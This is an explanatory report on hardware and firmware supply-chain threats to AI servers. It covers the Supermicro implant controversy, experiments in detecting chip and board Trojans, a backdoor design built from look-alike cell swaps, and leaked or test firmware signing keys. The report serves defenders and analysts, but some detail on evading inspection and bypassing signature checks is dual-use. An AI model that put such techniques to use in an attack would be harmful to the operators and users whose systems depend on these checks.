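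He had also told the reporter before publication that the story "didn't make sense". Altering the BMC's firmware would have been just as stealthy and far cheaper than designing a chip and getting it into production at a factory. Schneier (2018) made a similar point in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*. The cheaper alternative makes the story less likely, but intelligence services sometimes choose expensive methods, and the ANT catalog includes hardware implants paired with firmware ones.

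Bloomberg replied that FitzPatrick was not one of its 17 sources and that his quotation described a hypothetical attack, as the article made clear. It said people with direct knowledge of the compromised hardware had described and confirmed how the implant worked. 9to5Mac asked about the matching details and the catalog photo but got no answer.

FitzPatrick's 2019 notes end with a possible innocent explanation for the story. He thought most of its technical substance came from one or two people. Amazon may have found counterfeit or badly reworked parts, or its security team may have written a report on what implants could look like, and others mistook it for a discovery. Problems with BMC firmware at Apple could have become "malicious chips" in the retelling. This is a hypothesis, because he had to guess which anonymous statements came from the same person. He still thought there was some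 truth behind the story.

Joe Grand, another hardware expert quoted by Bloomberg, had told its reporters that finding such an implant in the wild would be like seeing "a unicorn jumping over a rainbow", according to Grand Idea Studio's *Joe Grand on Unicorn Spotting and Bloomberg’s Supply Chain Story* (2018). He was describing how rare such a find would be and did not say he had seen one. According to ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories*, Grand, FitzPatrick and Appleboum were the three named experts in the 2018 reports, and all three expressed reservations about how Bloomberg had presented the story.

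### A ladder of proof

Evidence for an implant can be ranked roughly by how many innocent explanations it rules out.

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous testimony | A reason to look | Several people may be repeating one report |
| Documents | A dated record that others can check | Forgery, or a study of possible attacks mistaken for a finding |
| Photographs | The part's appearance and position | Ordinary parts can look suspicious |
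| Physical board with chain of custody | Something to test, with a record of who has held it | Someone may have altered it before the record began |
| Teardown by two independent laboratories | Agreement about what the part is | Both may lack the design files or a golden sample |
| Demonstrated function | What the part can do | Debugging features can do similar things |
| Matching network traffic | Signs that someone used it | An implant may stay silent, or the traffic may have another cause |
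| Attribution | Who put it there | Often depends on secret intelligence |

Bloomberg's 2018 article offered the public only anonymous testimony, including some sources' descriptions of documents and photographs. The Ethernet report added a named witness who could be questioned, though not about where he had found the device.

Photographs are weaker evidence of an implant than people usually assume. FitzPatrick writes in *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that nearly every published picture of a supposed implant shows a device that lets counterfeit goods pass as genuine. His 2019 notes mention claims that the Ethernet jacks of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, contained a back door. The extra components turned out to be magnetic parts that protect networked equipment from high voltage and parts that handle power sent over the cable. River Loop points out that server makers also substitute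 parts between batches and leave some positions on a board empty, so a difference between two boards is not by itself a sign of tampering.

Most of the later steps depend on having a physical board, because two laboratories can't check each other's work without access to the same part. The custody record should start as early as possible, because a laboratory that receives an altered board can't tell whether the factory, a courier or a technician changed it. Appleboum said he had seen cases in which someone swapped equipment after it was installed.

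What an odd part does shows whether it is dangerous, but not the intent behind it. FitzPatrick explained in Fisher's *Q&A* that chipmakers have to build in ways to observe a chip from outside to get it working. These features look exactly like back doors to someone unfamiliar with them. He advises asking an engineer who has built that kind of component, even if that engineer is not a security specialist.

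Traffic can connect a part to its operator, but a tester may have to wait for it, as the beacon in Syria took months to call back. The address the part contacts may also belong to a hacked or rented computer, so even a complete recording of the traffic would not necessarily identify the state behind it.

### Why denials, clean boards and secrecy prove less than they seem to

A company's denial reflects only what the people answering the question know. The Swiss police investigated Crypto AG without learning what another office of their own government knew. Apple's denial is stronger than most because it is specific, follows repeated internal searches over about a year and went to Congress, where a false statement would have been dangerous for the executives who made it. The agencies' first statements add less evidence than they appear to, because DHS vouched for the companies' statements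 and the NCSC for the companies' assessments, and neither was reporting the result of its own investigation. Coats had access to secret intelligence, which gives his statement more weight, but an intelligence chief may also have reasons to conceal an ongoing operation.

Clean boards also rule out less than one would expect, because a small sample can easily miss rare tampering. If 300 randomly chosen boards are all clean, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one board in a hundred carries an implant. An attacker who targeted Elemental's boards would have left other customers' boards alone, so testing any number of those would not reveal the implants.

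Some people who believed Bloomberg suspected that a secret court order or national security letter was keeping the companies quiet. Such orders normally forbid disclosure but don't usually require a company to invent a detailed denial, and a company under one would more likely decline to comment. Apple said it was under no such order. If an order did exist, it would show that there was an investigation but not what it had found. Appleboum's nondisclosure agreement is even weaker evidence, since security firms sign these agreements with most clients, including those whose equipment turns out to be fine.

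### What the missing board implies

Michael Riley, one of the two Bloomberg reporters, said the day after the first article that "there is physical evidence out there in the world" and that it would be hard to keep more from emerging. Gruber (2021) agreed that such evidence would be hard to suppress, and took its continued absence as a reason to think the story was false. Schneier had made the same argument in November 2018, writing that if anyone had put chips on motherboards "en masse", a photo would already have appeared.

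The absence of a public specimen is stronger evidence against an implant the more likely a specimen was to surface. As an illustration, if someone starts at even odds that there was an implant, then 100 of 200 possible worlds have one. If a mass operation had a 90 percent chance of yielding a public specimen by now, 90 of those 100 worlds would have produced one. None has appeared, so only the other 10 remain, alongside the 100 worlds without an implant. The probability of an implant would then be 10 out of 110, or about 9 percent.

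A narrow and secret operation might have had only a 20 percent chance of yielding a specimen. In that case, if none has turned up, 80 of the 100 worlds with an implant remain alongside the 100 without one, and the probability of an implant falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

The even starting odds are arbitrary. Someone who started at one chance in ten would end up at about 1 percent for the mass operation and 8 percent for the narrow one. The calculation also leaves out the denials, which should lower all these figures somewhat.

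Bloomberg's original account, with almost 30 companies and thousands of servers, is much closer to a mass operation than a targeted one. Many people had a reason to open Supermicro machines after October 2018, and a part the size of a grain of rice is visible to anyone who knows where to look, but no specimen has been made public. The story is easier to believe if the chips went to very few machines, but Bloomberg did not report that. The narrow case is the relevant one for an AI developer, because a state that wanted one company's weights would have no reason to tamper with anyone else's servers. The lack of public specimens is very weak evidence against that risk.

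### Four other accusations

Other recent accusations have reached very different points on the ladder.

In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that US experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the power grid, and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. One of the two said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained undocumented cellular radios. Reuters could not determine how many units the experts had examined, and the sources named no manufacturer. Manufacturers often include radios for remote monitoring, so poor documentation is a plausible explanation. As with Bloomberg's 2018 article, the public has only the word of unnamed sources, since nobody has published photographs or test results.

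China's accusation against Nvidia concerns an actual AI accelerator. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no chip analysis or captured traffic. Nvidia denied it in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

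Chinese buyers had plenty of H20s to examine, and the government, having already accused Nvidia in public, would have gained by publishing a discovery. That it has not done so is only moderate evidence against the accusation, because a malicious circuit inside a chip would be much harder to find than an added part on a board, and Chinese agencies might prefer to keep a discovery secret. The regulator's concern about future tracking features was reasonable whatever the H20 contains.

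The dispute over the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made patient monitor, was about whether its dangerous behavior was deliberate. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the monitor's firmware contained a back door. When CISA connected a monitor to a simulated network, it sent patient data to a fixed internet address registered to a university. The firmware could also fetch files from that address and run them without checking them. The security company Claroty also examined the firmware and agreed that it was dangerous, but found the address in the manufacturer's manual, which tells hospitals to assign that address to their own central monitoring station. Claroty concluded that the cause was probably careless design.

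Two teams had examined the same product, and both identified its function and the address it contacted. A hospital could decide to disconnect the monitor on that evidence, because whoever controls the address could receive the data regardless of why the address is there, but the evidence did not support accusing China of spying.

The most complete public demonstration of a hardware backdoor involved a cheap smart-card chip, the FM11RF08S, which Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes for access cards like those used in offices and hotels. In August 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab showed that the chip accepts a secret key common to all cards of that model. Anyone who knows this key and has a few minutes with a card can recover the owner's keys and copy the card. Teuwen published the method, so other researchers could test it on their own cards.

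| Accusation | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro chip, 2018 | Anonymous testimony | Documents, photographs, a board |
| Ethernet connector, 2018 | One named witness | The board and its owner |
| Solar inverters, 2025 | Anonymous account of a teardown | Makers' names, test results |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | A regulator's accusation | Any technical evidence |
| Contec monitor, 2025 | Function examined by two teams | Agreement on purpose |
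| FM11RF08S card, 2024 | Function that others can reproduce | Who ordered it, and any known use by a state |

Even this case does not establish who was responsible. The back door is part of the chip's design, so no courier or assembly worker could have added it, but nobody outside the company knows whether an engineer intended it for testing, customer support or a malicious purpose. Teuwen also found that a related key opened older Fudan chips and even some old cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon, which is hard to explain by Chinese espionage alone.

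The older chips also cast some doubt on the 90 percent figure in the example above, because even a widely distributed back door goes undiscovered until someone runs the right test. By Teuwen's account, the back door dated back to at least 2007, in very cheap cards that researchers had studied for years, yet nobody published it until 2024.

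## Experiments in finding tampered chips and boards

The dispute over Supermicro's servers could not show how well inspection works, because the inspectors didn't know whether there was anything to find. A few groups have run controlled experiments in which they tampered with chips and circuit boards themselves, then counted how much of the tampering searchers found. The searchers did well on small, older chips and simple boards, but nearly all of them needed a trusted reference for comparison.

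### Checking a chip against its design file

A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. The factory offers a library of a few hundred cell types. The designer's software arranges the cells in rows and fills the gaps with filler cells, which perform no logical operation. Someone who alters the layout can replace filler with working cells, or swap a cell for one with a different function.

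Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether searchers could find such changes. Team member Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his PhD and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their design files. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer (nm) manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean finer features. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). Each chip then differed from its file in ten places, as it would if a factory had tampered with the chip. He changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells in all, and the searchers didn't know which ones.

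The searchers worked from the back of the chip because the cells are in the bottom layer, beneath the wiring. They milled and etched away the silicon until the cells were visible, which destroyed the chip. Then they took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined these into one image and corrected its slight distortion so that the cells lined up with the design file laid over it.

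The software then cut out the image of every cell. Where the file showed filler, it looked for vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots and indicate a working cell. Where the file showed a working cell, it compared the image with a reference cell of the same type from the same chip, and a person had to review any that it flagged as different.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
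|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms, 161 of which Puschner and colleagues traced to dust or debris. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip, where a single speck can hide a whole row. The team expected that a clean room, a microscope built for imaging chips and better software would improve the results.

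This is stronger evidence than most in the field because the searchers worked blind and the team published its images and code. But Moos placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

### Cells that look the same but do different things

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves had caused the misses. For each cell type, they aligned 50 images and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions. A pair scored 1 if all the vias were in the same places.

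Five pairs of cells scored 1, a perfect match, at 28 nm, as did one pair each at 90 nm and 40 nm. The closest pairs in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. In nearly all the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. Sharper pictures of the same kind can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in identical positions. A microscope technique that shows the impurities in the silicon might, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

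They used these pairs to design a back door in Ibex, an open-source processor core. Before a processor carries out a sensitive operation, a small circuit checks whether the program has permission. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made this check always succeed and required no new wiring. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the start-up checks.

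Nobody manufactured this chip. Dorschel and colleagues simulated the layout's behavior and used existing images of the same cells to judge how it would look under the microscope. They concluded that an inspection like the one in 2023 would not reveal the back door. Other tests might reveal it, because it is always active, so a program that tries a forbidden operation will succeed. A version that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

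The attacker in this study can only replace one cell with another from the same library, after the designer has finished. He can't alter the silicon's impurities, tamper with the manufacturing process or corrupt the designer's software. Dorschel and colleagues set these limits because they see no practical defense against a factory that can do anything. One person with access to the design files could carry out the swap, and the factory would make the chip in the normal way. A state that controls the factory could do much more, so the study is better evidence that inspection can fail than that its proposed defenses are enough.

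The study's method of comparing vias found all 24 swapped cells from the 2023 experiment, including the three that the first team had missed. It raised 91 false alarms at 28 nm, where the older method had raised 343 for swapped cells. But it raised more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software misidentified bright spots as vias.

A designer can also avoid the look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An AI developer that buys finished accelerators can't make that choice. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to become more common in newer generations, but they base this on only one library from each of four generations.

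### Leaving an attacker no room

Inspection would matter less if a finished layout had no space for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that tested this defense using an academic model of a 7 nm process. Four teams totaling 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting the layouts of six small encryption circuits. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 Trojans that would leak secrets, corrupt data or waste power.

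The defenders shrank the layouts, filled gaps with working parts and moved cells to break up the free space. Some layouts ended up more than 90 percent full, but none was free of gaps. The attackers made room by removing unnecessary parts, then used ordinary commercial design software to fit the Trojans in. With their most aggressive settings, they got every Trojan into every protected layout.

Most of these layouts broke manufacturing rules, so a factory probably could not have made them without repairs. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. This time 18 of 108 attempts had no violations, compared with one before, and each attempt took only tens of minutes. An attacker would have to fix the other 90 by hand.

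The contest shows that careful design makes tampering harder but doesn't prevent it. It did not test whether anyone would notice the tampering, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests after manufacturing might expose their Trojans. These Trojans all consisted of added cells, and the Bochum searchers had found every added cell on all four chips they examined. Comparing a 7 nm chip with its original design file might work equally well, but the contest produced no chips to compare.

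### Tests that leave the chip intact

Imaging is slow and usually destroys the chip, so *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) considers it suitable for a small set of suspect devices. Some X-ray methods can image a chip's inner structure without damaging it, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the sharpest need a particle accelerator as their light source. Infrared imaging is also harmless but can't show enough detail.

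Testers can instead measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs. This is much faster but worse at locating an extra circuit, and normal differences between chips can cause false alarms. Many of these methods need a golden sample, which Knechtel and colleagues consider unrealistic for a buyer who distrusts the factory.

Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, avoid the need for a golden sample by looking for unusual groups within a circuit's electromagnetic emissions. They tested their method on encryption circuits with four different Trojans and could clearly distinguish Trojan-free circuits from those with an active Trojan. But the Trojan has to be active during the measurement, so one that waits for a secret signal would probably stay hidden unless the tester happened to trigger it.

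### Comparing one board with another

Boards are easier to examine than chips because their parts are larger and the tester doesn't have to destroy them. The usual method is to photograph the board and have software compare the photo with one of a golden sample. *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the most popular form of optical inspection because it is cheap, fast and accurate. A camera can show an extra part on the surface, but not one beneath another component or between the board's layers.

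X-rays pass through the board, and researchers have proposed automated X-ray analysis for bare boards. But Jessurun and colleagues write that it can't be used on assembled boards because the mounted components spoil the image. River Loop X-rayed Supermicro boards, but that was a search by engineers for one particular thing, not a method for checking thousands of servers.

Comparing boards electrically can reveal parts that a camera can't see. Nearly every component on a board gets power from a shared network of conductors, and adding a component changes the network's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) used probes to measure this impedance on switched-off boards at frequencies from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. They first measured several genuine boards to learn how much these normally differ, and treated any board that differed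 by more as suspicious.

In one test, researchers built five clean copies of the Arduino Due, a small hobby computer board, and five copies with three Trojans each. Their measurements separated the two groups without error. The measurements also distinguished three genuine network cards from three counterfeits, even when the probe touched only the motherboard the card was plugged into.

The largest boards Zhu and colleagues tested were seven PC motherboards, each with hundreds of components. The boards came from two production lines, one of which the researchers treated as counterfeit. They again separated the groups perfectly, then discovered that the boards differed in a single transistor. The method was sensitive enough to detect this difference, but both lines were legitimate, so a buyer with a golden sample from the first would have suspected every board from the second. On another type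 of board, the production date of the main chip sometimes made more difference than replacing it with a recycled one. The researchers suggest recording genuine samples from each batch, which a buyer can do only if the manufacturer says when it changed parts.

An attacker can also try to hide a malicious chip from the probes. On the Arduino boards, measuring at one point gave an accuracy between 62 and 91 percent, depending on the point, while every combination of four points gave 100 percent. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues put a malicious chip next to capacitors that smooth the power supply. Measuring at one point then did little better than guessing, unless the point was right beside the malicious chip. A Trojan that took its power from a data line might avoid detection altogether. Zhu and colleagues did not try to find Trojans inside chips.

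All of these results came from a few dozen boards that the same team both altered and measured, so they are weaker evidence than the Bochum experiment. The team measured only one of the motherboard's more than 30 separate power networks, and an AI server has several large boards.

### When there is no golden sample

A buyer can ask the manufacturer for a golden sample, but it will share any change made to the whole production run. Zhu and colleagues mention that the buyer could instead take one board apart and study it until it can serve as the reference. This would take a lot of work for a server board, and the buyer would have to repeat it whenever the design changed.

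Optical methods that work without a golden sample check whether a board follows general design rules and whether its parts make sense together. They usually rely on machine learning, which needs many labeled pictures. Jessurun and colleagues published a collection of these that covers 93 boards and more than 71,000 labeled items, and they describe it as the largest of its kind. But 93 boards is a small sample for software that has to recognize an unfamiliar server board and tell a spy chip from a harmless substitution.

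The most direct attempt to replace the golden sample is Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik's *Parasitic Circus* (2024). They simulated a board from its design files, predicted its electrical measurements and compared the real board with the prediction. Their test board had 242 components, and they imitated tampering by changing the number of capacitors on it. A lower score meant a closer match to the simulation. For a design with five capacitors, a correctly built board scored 21, a board with two extra capacitors scored 60 and an empty board scored 1,316.

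The method was much less sensitive when the change was on a neighboring power network. For a three-capacitor design, the correct board scored 30 and a board missing the third capacitor scored 33, a gap that normal differences between boards could easily hide. The researchers also had to know roughly how each component behaves at high frequencies, and they note that even vendors may not have exact values. They left larger systems to future work.

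This "golden-free" method still requires a trusted reference, because it uses the design file in place of a physical sample. For most server boards, the manufacturer or its customer owns that file, so an outside tester would have to ask for it.

### How many servers a tester would have to open

All the methods above examine one unit at a time, and a small sample easily misses rare tampering, as the earlier example of 10 altered servers among 10,000 showed. If 10 servers are altered in a fleet of 100,000 and a tester examines 1,000 at random without missing any tampering in them, each altered server has a 99 percent chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all ten are outside is about 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, so the tester has about a 9.6 percent chance of finding at least one.

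If inspection catches only 92.5 percent of altered machines, the same share as the 37 of 40 changes found in the Bochum experiment, the probability falls to about 8.9 percent. The drop is so small that better microscopes would hardly help this tester, who would need a larger sample instead.

| Altered servers | Servers examined | Share of altered servers that inspection catches | Chance of finding at least one |
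|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 92.5% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 25,900 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 28,000 | 92.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 92.5% | 92.5% |

To reach 95 percent with perfect inspection, the tester would have to examine about 25,900 servers. For boards, this would be extremely tedious but possible, because photographs and electrical measurements don't damage them. For chips, it would be wildly impractical. AI servers commonly contain eight accelerators, so the tester would have to grind down more than 200,000 of them, about eight times as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

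Detection is less likely if a state has altered only one server. A random sample of 1,000 then has a 1 percent chance of including it, and the tester would have to examine 95,000 servers for a 95 percent chance. If inspection catches only 92.5 percent of alterations, even examining every server would fall short of 95 percent. Altering one server may be enough for the attacker if that server handles the keys that decrypt the model weights.

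The 92.5 percent figure is also only a stand-in for the chance of detecting a Trojan. It is the share of individual changes that the searchers found. A real Trojan may consist of several changes, and finding any one of them would reveal it, so inspection could succeed more often than the figure suggests. But if the attacker uses only look-alike cells, the detection rate could drop to nearly zero, and then no sample would be large enough.

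A tester can do much better by choosing from the machines an attacker could have reached. Suppose shipping records show that only 500 servers were at risk, because they spent a week in one warehouse. If all ten altered servers are among them, examining about 130 of the 500 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This works only if the records are complete and the tester has guessed correctly where the attacker had access.

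### From research chips to AI accelerators

The Bochum chips were tiny compared with an AI accelerator. Examining about one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours under the microscope. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on roughly 814 square millimeters, which would take one microscope about three and a half years to cover at the same speed. At the same rate of false alarms per square millimeter, people would have to check about 300,000 suspicious cells, or about 77,000 swapped-cell alarms with the improved method of Dorschel and colleagues.

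These are rough figures. A laboratory could use many microscopes, and machines built for imaging chips may be much faster. But the H100's features are much finer than those of a 28 nm chip, so each square millimeter would need more pictures. Puschner and colleagues concluded that their approach would scale to large chips if the images were good enough. That may be right for a well-funded laboratory, but their experiment did not test it.

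A tester could save time by imaging only the most sensitive circuits, such as those that keep the host computer out of the accelerator's memory. But finding those circuits among billions of transistors is difficult without the design files, which the chip designer has and an outside tester normally doesn't. Without the files, the tester could still compare two accelerators. This might reveal a chip altered for one customer, as long as the other chip was normal, but it would not reveal a Trojan in the masks.

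Researchers outside the chip companies can examine an accelerator's design in detail if the designer has published it. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to help check one module of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, an open-source design. In simulation, they sent the module 31 requests without any proof of permission, and it passed 30 on to other parts of the accelerator. Whether this is dangerous depends on what else in the system controls access to the module. The check looked for weaknesses in the design before manufacture, so it would not have detected a change made at the factory.

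The Bochum experiment and its 2026 follow-up, which compare microscope images of a chip with its design file, both assume that the file is clean. If the Trojan was already in the file, the chip would match it and the searchers would have nothing to flag.

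## Leaked signing keys and flawed update checks in server firmware

Inspecting a server with a microscope or an electrical probe would not reveal altered firmware. The main obstacle for the attacker is the signature check. Researchers can study these checks on a much larger scale than chips or boards, because vendors offer many firmware files for download. They have found leaked keys, test keys in finished products and faulty checking code, some of it in servers built for AI.

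### How a device checks an update

A vendor signs a hash of each new firmware file with a private key, and every device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), a study by the firmware security company Binarly, describes how the BMCs on Supermicro servers check an update. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the new file. It then reads a table in the new file that lists the regions the signature covers, and computes one hash over all of them. It uses the public key to check the signature against this hash, and installs the file only if they match.

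Someone with physical access to the server can bypass the update check by writing directly to the firmware chip, so the server also needs a check at start-up. On many machines with Intel processors, Boot Guard verifies the first firmware that runs. Secure Boot later verifies the program that loads the operating system. These start-up checks matter most against interdiction, while the update check matters most against an attacker who gets in over the network.

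Either kind of check fails if an attacker gets the private signing key. It also fails if a shipped product still accepts a test key, since developers often share test keys with other companies and guard them less carefully. If the checking code has a flaw, the attacker doesn't need a key. An attacker who gets into the vendor's build system, as in the SolarWinds attack, doesn't need one either, because the vendor then signs the malicious code itself.

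### Keys that leaked from PC makers

Binarly keeps a large collection of firmware images, the complete files that a vendor installs on a device, and scans them for keys whose private halves have become public. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports the results for three leaks.

In October 2022, a GitHub user posted six gigabytes of firmware files from LC/FC, a contract manufacturer for Lenovo. The files were for computers with Intel's Alder Lake processors and included five private Boot Guard keys and one key for a sensor controller. Together, the keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. It is still unclear whether the user posted the files by mistake or on purpose.

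In April 2023 the Money Message ransomware group deliberately published 1.5 terabytes of data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The data included four Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. It also included an Intel key for computer manufacturers. Matrosov and Pagani found this key in 14 devices from different companies, so a break-in at one manufacturer can expose another's customers.

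Clevo, which builds laptops that other brands sell, leaked its Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. Matrosov and Pagani write that they found the keys in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* also lists 15 images, but only 12 carry Gigabyte's name, covering eight laptop models. Of the other three, one is for an XPG laptop and two have no brand. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, warned in *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* in October 2025 that Clevo had removed the package but had announced no public remedy.

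### Why a vendor can't withdraw a fused key

Clevo may not have had a remedy to offer. Boot Guard has to start from something an attacker can't change, so the manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses that it can set only once. At startup, the machine checks the key in the firmware against this hash. Nobody can reset the fuses, so an attacker can't substitute another key, but the manufacturer can't replace a leaked key either. New firmware doesn't help, since the machine will accept it only if it is signed with the old key. In practice the owner has to replace the board or accept the risk.

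In Binarly's data, the share of firmware using leaked Boot Guard keys peaked around 2023, but some firmware released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks.

Some chips have spare slots for additional keys and a fuse that disables a stolen one. These help only if the designer included them before the chip shipped and the manufacturer has a second key that the thief didn't get. Otherwise, the manufacturer has few good options. In October 2026, Keystone, which makes hardware wallets for storing cryptocurrency, said that a break-in at its website had exposed the key that proves its devices are genuine, so forgers could make counterfeits that pass the company's check. According to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026), the company decided to destroy the devices. An AI developer could hardly destroy a cluster that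 cost billions of dollars.

The web handles stolen keys much better. In the same month, someone compromised eight keys belonging to eMudhra, which issues certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that browser makers blocked the keys with an update. Chrome's team also searched the public logs where issuers record their certificates and found no fraudulent ones. Firmware vendors generally don't keep a public log of signatures. Someone with a stolen key can sign a file on their own computer, and the vendor will have no record of it.

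Secure Boot is somewhere between the two, because it has an updatable list of programs that a machine should refuse to run. But Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy published by the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, lacked entries in Microsoft's copy. Vendors that used the forum's copy left their devices open to a publicly known Secure Boot bypass for more than six months.

### Test keys in finished products

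AMI writes firmware that many computer makers adapt for their own products. It supplied them with a test version of the platform key, which is the master key of Secure Boot. The test key was labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and the makers were supposed to replace it. Some never did, and the private half of one such key had leaked. Binarly published this finding as PKfail in July 2024 and reported that it affected around 10 percent of the firmware it had examined.

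According to Binarly's *PKfail* (2024), vendors had used the same keys in client computers and servers, and one manufacturer had used the same keys in firmware for several brands. Binarly also set up a free website where people could upload firmware for checking. TechSpot later reported that 791 of more than 10,000 uploaded images, roughly 8 percent, had an untrusted key. These included firmware for voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

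The share of affected devices fell sharply after the disclosure, apparently because of it, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found none among devices released that year. AMI's *An Efficient Approach Toward System Development Requires a Commitment to Best Practices* points the company's partners to a signing service that keeps their private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key.

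Binarly then looked for the same problem in BMC firmware and found a key in Supermicro's whose certificate names the issuer as "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST" and doesn't expire until 2070. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* confirms the problem in the firmware of one server board and lists 25 other models that are probably affected. At each stage of start-up, the firmware tries several keys and continues if any of them verifies the signature. Anyone with the private half of the test key could therefore sign a complete replacement for the BMC's firmware. Binarly did not find the private half, and it couldn't be sure which keys the chip's fuses held because it had only the firmware files and not the server.

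Supermicro rejected the report in July 2024. In a statement quoted by Binarly (2024), it said that its products were not affected because it protects each firmware image with multiple signatures. It added that the key had not leaked and that it guards test keys about as carefully as production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key hasn't leaked but doubt the rest, since Supermicro's production certificates expire sooner and seem to come from a hardware security module. Months after the report, the latest firmware for the affected devices still contained the key. Supermicro is right that a secret test key is as good as any other secret key, but its customers must rely on its word about how many people have had access to a key that Supermicro itself labeled untrustworthy.

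AMD made a related mistake with its processors. Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that determines how its instructions behave, and the processor checks a signature before accepting new microcode. Google's security team found that this check relied on an example key published by NIST, the US standards agency, which let the team forge updates that AMD processors accepted. An attacker needs privileged access to the server first, but could then change how the processor behaves. AMD first listed only its EPYC server processors as affected and later added the Ryzen line for PCs. AMD could correct the error with a microcode update, which manufacturers can't do for a leaked Boot Guard key.

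### One flaw, three rounds of repairs

Supermicro's BMCs also had a flaw in the code that checks firmware updates. The uploaded file includes a table that lists which regions to check, and the BMC relied on this table before confirming that it was genuine. An attacker could therefore influence what the BMC checked and get altered firmware accepted with a signature that was still valid. NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw.

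| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supermicro publishes a patch for CVE-2024-10237 |
| September 2025 | Binarly describes a way around the patch (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw on other boards (CVE-2025-6198), and Supermicro issues new fixes |
| October 2025 | Binarly reports that the fix for CVE-2025-6198 is incomplete |
| January 2026 | Supermicro patches the remaining holes in both fixes (CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007) |

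Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, found that Supermicro's second fix for one board removed the checks added by the first. He reviewed the code of the January 2026 versions and concluded that they close the vulnerability, which took Supermicro more than a year and three full release cycles.

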